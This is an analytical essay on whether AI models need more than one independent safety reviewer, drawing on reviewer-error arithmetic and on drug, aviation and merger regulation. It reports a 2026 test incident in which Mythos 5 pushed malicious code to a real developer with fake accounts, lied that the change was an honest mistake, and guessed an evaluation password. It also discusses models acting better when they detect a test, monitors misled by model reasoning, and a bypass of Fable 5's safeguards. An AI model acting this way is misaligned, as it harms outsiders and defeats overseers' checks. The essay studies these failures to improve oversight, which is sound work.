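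Suppose two reviewers each approve 20% of dangerous models (false clearance) and refuse 10% of safe ones (false refusal), and a developer needs both approvals. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, they both approve a dangerous model 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They both approve a safe model 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so false refusal rises to 19%.

Real reviewers share methods and read each other's reports. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first one's result half the time and judges independently the other half. The false clearance rate is then 12%, halfway between 20% for one reviewer and 4% for two independent reviewers. The false refusal rate is 14.5%, halfway between 10% and 19%.

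The value of the second veto depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous, an independent second reviewer would stop 16 more dangerous models and block 81 more safe ones. The veto is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is surely true of a model that could help somebody start an epidemic, but perhaps not of one that sometimes gives poor legal advice. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, releasing one would have to be more than about 56 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

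Copying halves both the number of dangerous models the second review stops and the number of safe models it blocks, so these thresholds don't change. But the second review still costs the same, so each dangerous model it stops costs twice as much.

### When one approval is enough

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organizing such decisions in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it, while in a polyarchy one reviewer's acceptance is enough. The polyarchy lets through more good projects and more bad ones, and neither arrangement is better in general.

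With the error rates above, two independent reviewers in a polyarchy would pass 36% of dangerous models and refuse only 1% of safe ones. Roughly the same thing happens when a developer can choose among licensed verifiers and show a court only the favorable report. Polyarchy suits decisions where a bad choice does little harm and a missed opportunity is a large loss, such as funding research, so it is a poor fit for catastrophic risks.

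With three reviewers, a government could require two approvals out of three, which would reduce both kinds of error.

| Rule | Dangerous models passed | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two, both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Two, both must approve, second copies half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two, one approval is enough | 36% | 1% |
| Three, two must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |

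The third reviewer would need to examine only the models on which the other two disagreed, about 194 in 1,000. A government that could fund only a few extra reviews would do well to use them on those models.

### What an approval is worth against a warning

We can use the same numbers to work out how much weight an approval deserves when somebody later raises an alarm. Again, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A reviewer working alone would warn about 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, so a model it warns about has an 80 in 170, or 47%, chance of being dangerous.

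Suppose that an authority with the same error rates has examined all 1,000 models. It would have approved 20 of the dangerous models and 810 of the safe ones, so its approval reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. An independent second reviewer would warn about 16 of those 20 and 81 of those 810. The chance that a model with both an approval and a warning is dangerous is therefore 16 in 97, or about 16%.

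The approval considerably lowers the probability that the model is dangerous, but that probability is still higher than it was before anybody examined the model. In this example a warning is stronger evidence than an approval, because dangerous models receive warnings eight times as often as safe ones, while safe models receive approval only 4.5 times as often as dangerous ones.

A more reliable approval would lower the chance of danger further. If the authority missed only 2% of dangerous models, the chance of danger after the same warning would be about 2%. But if the authority tested only for cyberattacks and the warning is about viruses, the approval is irrelevant and the chance stays at 47%.

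The warning can also be more reliable. False alarms are very rare when others can reproduce the finding, as with the university group's prompt, so even a thorough approval can't offset such a warning.

If the second reviewer copies the authority's result half the time, its agreement is worth less, and two approvals leave a 1.5% chance of danger, compared with about 0.5% if the reviewers are independent. But a reviewer that disagrees with the authority can't have copied it, so the chance of danger after its warning is still 16%. So a warning from an institute that usually follows the Americans deserves as much attention as one from an institute that never does.

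### The argument for duplication

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau disputed the view, common among people who reorganize governments, that having two offices do the same work is wasteful. He gave the example of a car with two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each independently fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, and a third circuit reduces this to one in a thousand. Engineers can therefore build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, and Landau thought governments could do something similar with agencies.

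The brakes are like a rule that both reviewers must approve, since either can stop the model. The example leaves out brakes that come on when they shouldn't. For AI models, the equivalent is refusing safe models, which is the main drawback of adding vetoes. A second reviewer that can only publish its findings can't block a safe model itself, but an authority that reads those findings may still block more safe models.

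Landau's arithmetic also assumes that the circuits fail independently. In *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of redundancy in government, Jonathan Bendor argued that overlapping agencies can improve reliability even when they are only partly independent. In the example above, a second reviewer that copies the first half the time helps less than an independent one would, but it still lowers false clearance from 20% to 12%.

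### Reviewers who rely on each other

Neither calculation accounts for reviewers who work less hard because somebody else is also checking. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) presents a mathematical model in which agencies choose how much effort to make. When either agency can achieve a result that both want, each would prefer to leave the work to the other. Ting found that several agencies can be less reliable than one.

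Suppose that two independent reviewers become less careful and each miss 45% of dangerous models. Together they miss 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, slightly more than one careful reviewer misses alone, and the public pays for two reviews. If each missed only 30%, they would together miss 9%. But if the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time, individual miss rates of about 31% are enough to cancel the benefit of a second review.

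In Ting's model, duplication can help when the agencies' preferences differ from those of the official who oversees them, but it is unnecessary when one agency wants much the same as the official. For AI, this adds to the case for a second reviewer where people doubt the first one's independence. If the only worry is that the first reviewer lacks staff, hiring more may be better.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, made a broader case against redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which asks whether more guards make nuclear sites more secure. Extra guards may rely on one another, as Ting's agencies do. They can also add new ways for security to fail, since any of them could be a thief. Managers who feel better protected may also take more risks.

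An AI developer might likewise test less carefully, or submit riskier models, because two governments will check its work. With the numbers above, one careful reviewer lets through 20 of 100 dangerous models, and two independent reviewers would let through that many only if developers submitted 500 dangerous models. Reviewers becoming less careful seems the more serious problem, because a much smaller change would cancel the benefit of a second review.

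Governments could test whether several reviews catch more errors than one by occasionally giving reviewers a model with a known fault. UK AISI has done related research. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. If two institutes separately examined the same set of models with known faults, the results would show how often each misses a fault and, most important for deciding whether to pay for both reviews, how often both miss the same one.

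### Two accounts of the same incident

A test that went wrong in July 2026 led to two detailed reviews of one model's behavior. UK AISI had given seven models hacking exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks and left them connected to the internet. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

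After Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to solve one exercise by permitted means, it turned to software maintained by a real developer who had no connection with the exercise. The model submitted a malicious change to the developer's code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When another developer warned that the change was malicious, the model claimed it was an honest mistake and tried again. The change was never accepted, and UK AISI found no real harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

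In August the institute's researchers did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI and Anthropic then investigated, and both published their analyses on the same day in October.

For UK AISI's analysis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the exercise just before the attack, with a simulated internet. In a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly,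 it needed only about four edits to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise.

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated exercises and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or less.

Anthropic worked from the original records. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions. In six of them, according to XenoSpectrum, the model had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password.

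The two analyses therefore added different evidence. UK AISI ran new exercises and showed that the problem isn't limited to one model or company, which Anthropic could not have learned from its own model's records. Anthropic read the other runs and found what else Mythos 5 did with real internet access, which simulated exercises can't fully reproduce.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Claude models did much better, but they differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. UK AISI says it can't separate that explanation from another, that the newer models more often suspected their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of samples.

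The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models. If training solved the problem, the models should also behave well in ordinary use, but they might not if they behaved well because they recognized the test. Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation, but it also knows how it trained the models, and UK AISI says it lacked that information. A reviewer with UK AISI's independence and Anthropic's access would be better placed than either organization to judge which explanation is right.

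The two analyses were published separately, but they were also not fully independent. The teams studied the same records and discussed their findings as they worked. UK AISI ran its simulations on its own version of Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Claude model Opus 5 to conduct them and classify the results. Opus 5 was also one of the eight models in the new exercises. If Claude models tend to overlook some kind of misconduct, UK AISI's classifier might overlook it too.

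Still, their agreement about Mythos 5 is substantial evidence. Anthropic had a commercial reason to blame the way the institute ran the test, and it had some grounds for doing so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Some exercises also contained configuration errors that put the intended solution off limits. Anthropic nevertheless found its own model far more likely to attack than the others, which is more convincing than the same finding from a rival would have been.

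The outside test also seems to have found something that the developer's own assessment did not show. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it rated the model's behavior roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In UK AISI's new exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, against 8% for Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's assessment covered much more than hacking and Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in about three-quarters of its samples. But it suggests that a second reviewer can help just by putting a model in a different situation.

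Small differences in method can also change the result. When UK AISI asked models whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven it compared often answered yes and then attacked anyway. When it asked whether the developer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answer and their behavior. Two careful institutes that each asked a different one of these questions could have published conflicting findings about GPT-5.5.

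### Other models that more than one body examined

One incident can't show how closely two reviewers' errors match. Measuring that would take separate verdicts from each reviewer on many models, and a way to learn later which verdicts were right. The published record isn't well suited to this, because government institutes often test together and publish one conclusion.

UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and an international joint exercise tested AI agents in 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. Joint work lets institutes share scarce experts and improve their methods. But a reader who sees only the agreed conclusion can't tell whether the teams reached it separately or one persuaded the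 other. The institutes could easily fix this by publishing their separate conclusions alongside the joint one.

Some tests fall between a joint review and a separate one. UK AISI, for example, tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in collaboration with Anthropic. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, would sabotage research on AI safety. They found no confirmed sabotage, but models frequently refused to help. Refusals are hard to classify because one reviewer might see caution where another sees an obstacle to safety work. Reviewers would need to agree on how to classify refusals before anyone could count the reviewers' errors.

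METR and Anthropic disagreed more clearly. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic concluded that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the company's threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in capability. He argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic can't be confident of its conclusion in light of METR's report. Without that report, readers would have had only Anthropic's assessment of itself on this question.

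Preparing for an outside review can also expose an error. After searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, Anthropic announced in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity.

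Anthropic found the missing records before METR had examined anything, because somebody else was going to look. Ting's model predicts the opposite effect, that people take less care when they expect another check. The terms of the review may have helped. Anthropic agreed to give METR records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. A developer that expects a check this thorough has more reason to be careful than one that expects a brief test of the finished product.

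### Models that recognize a test

If a model can recognize a test and behaves better because of it, every tester sees the better behavior. The error comes from the model, so testers can make the same mistake even if they share no methods, staff or funding.

Suppose that one dangerous model in ten recognizes every test and behaves well in it, so that no reviewer catches it. A reviewer that misses 20% of dangerous models overall must then miss about 11% of the others. Two such reviewers, independent in every other way, would together miss about 11% of all dangerous models rather than the 4% calculated earlier, and ten would still miss 10%.

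Recent models often suspect they are being tested. In UK AISI's new exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend. Even Mythos 5, which rarely raised the possibility while it worked, identified this purpose in 45% of its answers when the researchers later asked what the exercise was for.

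A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. Anthropic tries to measure this effect by examining its models' internal workings. Its investigators found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the records they audited, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the other test results for the effect.

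Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of UK AISI's samples, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt, so the 32% figure could overstate what it would do on the real internet. But that belief is not a safe excuse, because it can be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real developer as simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

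This kind of reasoning can mislead reviewers in another way, because many of them, including UK AISI, rely heavily on what a model writes while it works. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake.

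Another institute running simulated exercises would catch few of these shared errors. A reviewer with a different kind of evidence could catch more, for instance by checking what a model did in its everyday work inside the company. OpenAI found that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in only 0.76% of internal traffic, so this problem should affect records of ordinary work less than it affects tests.

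## What happened when other industries had more than one reviewer

Few AI models have had two separate reviews, so most of the evidence on what a second review adds must come from other fields. Drug companies, aircraft makers and companies planning large mergers often need permission from several national authorities, and those authorities sometimes disagree.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier, received an application to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug was already sold in more than 20 countries as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness, and the American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, regarded approval as a formality. Kelsey found testimonials instead of the clinical data she expected, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S.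 from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, noticed a claim that no dose was lethal and said this could not be claimed of any other substance.

The following February, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had suffered nerve damage while taking thalidomide. She told Merrell that it had apparently known about the nerve damage and not disclosed it openly, and she asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. A Merrell executive complained to her superior, who backed her. Kelsey rejected the application four times for insufficient data. During Merrell's fifth attempt, doctors and officials abroad traced a rise in birth defects to the drug, and Merrell withdrew the application.

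Worldwide, thalidomide left about 8,000 babies with missing or malformed limbs, and it may have killed thousands more in the womb. The FDA later identified 17 American cases, ten of them linked to pills that the drugmaker Merrell had given to 1,267 doctors for what it called a trial.

Thalidomide is only partly a story of one regulator catching what the others missed, though people usually tell it that way. Companies sold the drug in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, but not all of those countries had examined it. Britain had no official safety review of new drugs until after the disaster. Kelsey didn't discover the birth defects. Routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic, as *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* explains, so a regulator who repeated them would have got the same result. She refused to accept weak evidence, and while Merrell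 tried to change her mind, the harm to families in other countries revealed the danger, which was evidence that would not have existed if every country had waited.

She also had a deadline, because a 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an application. Congress did not require the agency's consent before a company could sell a drug until 1962, after thalidomide. Gottheimer's bill on AI models, which sets a deadline for the NSA, is closer to the 1938 rule.

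### How often American and European drug regulators agree

*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) compared FDA and European Medicines Agency (EMA) decisions on 107 new drugs between 2014 and 2016. The agencies' first decisions agreed in 91% of cases. According to *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019), the FDA at first declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the EMA at first declined one that the FDA approved. After companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, the agencies disagreed about only two drugs, both of which the EMA had approved.

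The agencies disagreed most often because they reached different conclusions about whether a drug worked, and next most often because they had seen different data. The EMA explains in its summary of the study that companies tended to apply to the FDA first, so the EMA often received extra trials or longer follow-up. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it had usually received additional data that the EMA had seen in its first review, so some of the disagreements were due to timing.

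Much of the 91% agreement could arise by chance, so it is a weaker argument for relying on one review than it seems. Companies rarely take a drug to both agencies unless they expect approval. If each agency independently approved a random 95% of applications, the two would still agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The study also cannot show how often both agencies made the same mistake. It covers only drugs on which both reached a decision, and officials of the two agencies wrote it. The agencies also talk to each other constantly, which the EMA's head of human medicines gives as a reason for the high agreement.

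The two agencies agree less when the evidence is at an earlier stage. *Considering Global Development* looks at 176 products for which companies asked both agencies for support reserved for promising new treatments. The agencies gave the same answer for 63.6% of them, saying yes to 55 and no to 57. Because yes and no were about equally common, random answers would have matched about half the time. The paper also checks the records for 58 of the disagreements and finds only seven in which the agencies had received different data.

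Reviews of AI models probably resemble these early requests more than finished drug applications, because the methods are immature. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer center, said that drug reviews have an "inherent degree of subjectivity" and that the more problems an application has, the more regulators are likely to differ (Citeline's *New Oncologics Overwhelmingly Approved In US Before EU*).

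### Aducanumab

Biogen, the maker of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, stopped both of the drug's large trials early because they seemed bound to fail. Later analyses of the results were inconsistent, but the drug did reduce amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2021 the FDA accepted this reduction as a sign of likely benefit and granted accelerated approval, which required Biogen to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

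The EMA rejected the drug because it saw too little evidence that removing amyloid helped patients and was worried about abnormalities on their brain scans, according to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025).

Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. That doesn't prove the EMA right, because few Americans had been able to get it after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, declined to pay for it outside clinical trials. Medicare's decision was in effect another second review, but Medicare had to decide whether taxpayers should buy the drug, while the FDA had decided whether Biogen could sell it.

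The EMA is not always stricter than the FDA, and it sometimes reverses its decisions. It refused lecanemab, a similar drug that the FDA approved in 2023, and then approved it on re-examination in November 2024. In 2021 it approved roxadustat, a drug for anemia in kidney patients that the FDA rejected over the risk of blood clots. One of roxadustat's developers had also changed its analysis of the trial data after the fact, which made the drug look better.

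### What patients pay for a second review

Many more patients have waited for drugs that both agencies eventually approved. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reports that the agencies' decisions were nearly identical in recent years, but that European approval came a median of about 12 months after American approval. A year is a long time for somebody with advanced breast cancer, and the second review of these drugs hardly ever changed the decision.

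The delay is shorter for medicines in general. *Europe's pharmaceutical innovation gap* (Wilsdon, Sablek and colleagues, 2026) covers 333 medicines that both agencies approved between 2016 and 2025. The EMA took a median of 146 days longer than the FDA to assess them, and companies applied to it a median of 49 days later. The German drug industry's association commissioned the report, but *Pharma Looks To America First*, from the trade publication Pink Sheet, also found a delay, with American approval coming first for 80% of products, by close to six months.

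Duplicate review causes only some of this delay, because companies often choose to apply first in the United States, where the market is larger and prices are higher. The wait sometimes gives European officials better evidence, and the EMA's review delays access only for European patients.

A few reviews do look like pure duplication. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a 2026 study of cancer drugs that had received expedited FDA approval, compares the FDA's decisions with later ones by regulators elsewhere. The sample was 36 combinations of a drug and a disease, according to RAPS. The EMA later approved 28 of them. For 19 of those, it used the same main trials as the FDA but differed on something else, such as which patients to include or how recent the data were. Australia's regulator matched the FDA on every point in 5 of 18 cases, yet those five reviews still took a median of 394 days, compared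 with 382 for the others.

Having to apply twice could also keep a drug from ever reaching the second market. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined 814 American approvals of drugs for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023. By the end of 2023, the EU had not authorized 271 of them, but the EMA had refused only nine. Companies had apparently never applied for most of the rest. Ding and colleagues suspect that the companies saw too little money in Europe. If so, automatic recognition of American approvals would bring some of these drugs to Europe, but not most.

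An AI developer can offer a finished model in another country at little extra cost, so an additional review would be a larger share of the cost of entering that market than it is for a drug company. Developers might therefore stay out of a small country that insisted on a full review.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two approvals can also rest on a single analysis. Boeing built the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an old design, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on only one sensor. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

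The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it the same month. Under an agreement with the United States, EASA concentrated on regulatory differences and on features it had been told were new, such as the engines and the cockpit displays. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately identified MCAS as new or critical. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that his agency had become less and less involved in American projects after the agreement took effect in 2011, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

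The FAA had not looked closely at MCAS either. After the crashes it set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf could accept about 40% of the certification plans at the start and more later. The FAA eventually delegated the safety documents on MCAS to them too. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

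Most aviation authorities delegate work to manufacturers, and the team did not object to the practice itself. Its main complaint was that the FAA knew too little to supervise the work it delegated to Boeing. During development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but it did not update some of the documents it gave the FAA, and the description of the system was scattered across several documents. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not fully know about the system. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

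A careful second reviewer could still have missed some of the errors. Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly within four seconds of a fault, a figure in line with FAA guidance. The team found no studies that supported that guidance and several that contradicted it. A foreign authority that followed the same guidance would have accepted Boeing's assumption.

After the first crash, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency instructions on the day they came out. After the second, the authorities stopped waiting for one another. China grounded the plane on March 11, 2019, while the FAA was still telling other countries about planned improvements. EASA followed on March 12, and Canada and the United States on March 13. The earlier groundings show the value of being able to act without the first reviewer's agreement, although nobody can say whether acting up to two days before the United States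 saved lives.

### How the other authorities checked the plane again

Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* points out that the FAA's permission to fly again covered only airlines under its jurisdiction, so each foreign authority had to make its own decision. EASA spent more than 20 months on its review and examined the whole flight control system. During this work, reviewers found that damage to a single bundle of wires could also force the nose down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. When EASA's pilots tested failures in Boeing's simulator, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA banned one type of high-precision approach because tests did not fully support it.

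Ky said that EASA had done its own flight tests and simulator sessions and had not relied on others. EASA's report records one small exception. For one failure, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic limited its access to the simulator.

EASA cleared the plane in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. It required the same physical changes, according to Engineering News (2021). That doesn't show the second review was unnecessary, because EASA, Canada and Brazil had worked with the FAA on those changes for more than a year, and the FAA's list was partly theirs. At EASA's insistence, Boeing also agreed to make the sensor readings more reliable in a later version and then to upgrade the planes already flying.

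Certification has changed since then, though authorities still rely on one another for much of the work. Ky announced that EASA would assess safety-critical systems on American aircraft itself and warned that this would cause delays (Travel Weekly). In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about such systems and restricts what the FAA may delegate before it has checked the assumptions about pilots.

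If an AI institute tested only the capabilities a developer or another government had listed as new, it would be where EASA was in 2017. Under the kind of reliance the WHO recommends, the institute could reasonably accept other people's test results, but it should decide for itself what needs testing.

### Microsoft and Activision

Any one competition authority can stop a merger almost everywhere, because two companies can't easily combine in some countries and stay separate in others. In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the *Call of Duty* games, for about $69 billion. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked the deal in April 2023 because it thought Microsoft would keep Activision's games from rival cloud gaming services, which stream games from remote computers. Microsoft already had an estimated 60 to 70% of the cloud gaming market.

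Less than three weeks later, the European Commission cleared the deal. It had the same worry, but it accepted Microsoft's promise to let people in Europe stream Activision's games on any rival service for ten years and to give those services free licenses. The CMA had rejected a similar offer, partly because officials would have had to police it for a decade in a fast-changing market.

Microsoft then offered the CMA a different deal. Ubisoft, a French games company, would get the streaming rights outside Europe to all of Activision's existing games and any released in the next 15 years. The CMA approved the new deal in October 2023, and Microsoft completed the purchase the same day, 21 months after announcing it.

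The British refusal changed the result. In most of the world, rival streaming services can now get Activision's games from Ubisoft instead of relying on Microsoft to keep a promise. It is less clear that players are better off, because cloud gaming is still a small business and nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done under the licenses alone. The second review probably produced a somewhat better remedy, but it put a heavy burden on the companies and the regulator. The companies spent months not knowing whether the deal would survive, and the CMA had to investigate twice.

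The two authorities mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about which safeguard to trust. Microsoft probably wouldn't have given up the streaming rights in response to a critical report. This is the best argument in these cases for letting a second AI reviewer refuse approval, because a developer that can't launch has a strong reason to offer a better safeguard.

### When a second review is worth paying for

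A second reviewer is most useful when it has evidence the first one lacked. EASA learned more from its own pilots in a simulator than it could have by rereading Boeing's documents. New evidence matters less when the judgment is close. In 2017 the FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease after a trial in which patients taking it went to the hospital less often for pain crises. The EMA's committee considered the main study in 2019 and concluded that it had not shown this effect. One of them was presumably wrong, and a single review would not have shown how uncertain the answer was.

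The reviewers should also answer to different people. Kelsey's superior could back her against Merrell because neither of them worked for the company, whereas the employees who checked MCAS for the FAA worked for Boeing. Industry funding matters less than one might expect. The FDA and the EMA both refuse drugs, although according to Lau and Seifert, company fees covered 69% of the FDA's budget for regulating human drugs in 2024 and were expected to cover more than 90% of the EMA's budget in 2025. A drug company must pay the agency, but it can't take its application to a more lenient one in the same market. Under the proposals for private verifiers, an AI developer often could choose a more lenient verifier.

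If a second reviewer never refuses a product, the products may all be excellent, or the reviews may not be thorough. In 2017 EASA had the legal power to reject the 737 MAX, but it had no reason to do so over a system it barely knew about. Counting refusals is an imperfect test because companies sometimes withdraw applications they expect to be refused. It would be better to count restrictions and withdrawals too, and to ask whether the reviewer has ever found a serious problem on its own.

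These cases are all famous because something went wrong or somebody disagreed, so they make second reviews look more useful than they usually are. Few people have heard that the FDA and the EMA reached the same result on 95% of the generic drug applications they both reviewed between 2017 and 2020. Regulators relied on one another's aircraft certificates for years while airliners had only one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to JATR. The harm from waiting for a second review is also easy to overlook. When a woman dies of breast cancer in the year before Europe approves a drug, her family may never learn that the drug existed.

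A government deciding how many reviews an AI model needs should therefore give more weight to complete counts than to famous failures. The comparison of 107 drugs comes closest to such a count, but it does not record which agency turned out to be right.

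## How US pre-release testing affected other testers in 2026

UK AISI needs AI developers' consent to test their models, and in 2026 that consent began to depend on what the US government wanted. By contrast, a drug company that wants to sell in Europe has to show the EMA its trial data, whatever the FDA has decided.

In spring 2026, US government testing did not keep other testers out. CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI became public in May, and its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The US government and UK AISI both tested Fable 5 within a few weeks, before Anthropic released it and Mythos 5 on June 9. Along with several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's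 safeguards, and none of them found a method that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Anthropic put strong safeguards on Fable and sold it to the public. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

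On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department acted after the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

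The order began with an outside assessment by Amazon. The government had already tested the safeguards, but it still acted on Amazon's finding. The case gives supporters of independent assessment a clear example of why testing should continue after an official review.

The order then stopped most other outside testing of the model. A university group with an ordinary account could no longer prompt it. The ban on foreign nationals also covered UK AISI's British staff, who had helped test the safeguards a few weeks earlier. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

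This was a bad time to lose outside testers, because the people involved disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could produce the results Amazon had obtained from Fable. It also said CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after they changed and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, one office of the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards on a model that the department had forced off the market. But the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. A published test by someone with no stake in the result would have been very useful in those weeks.

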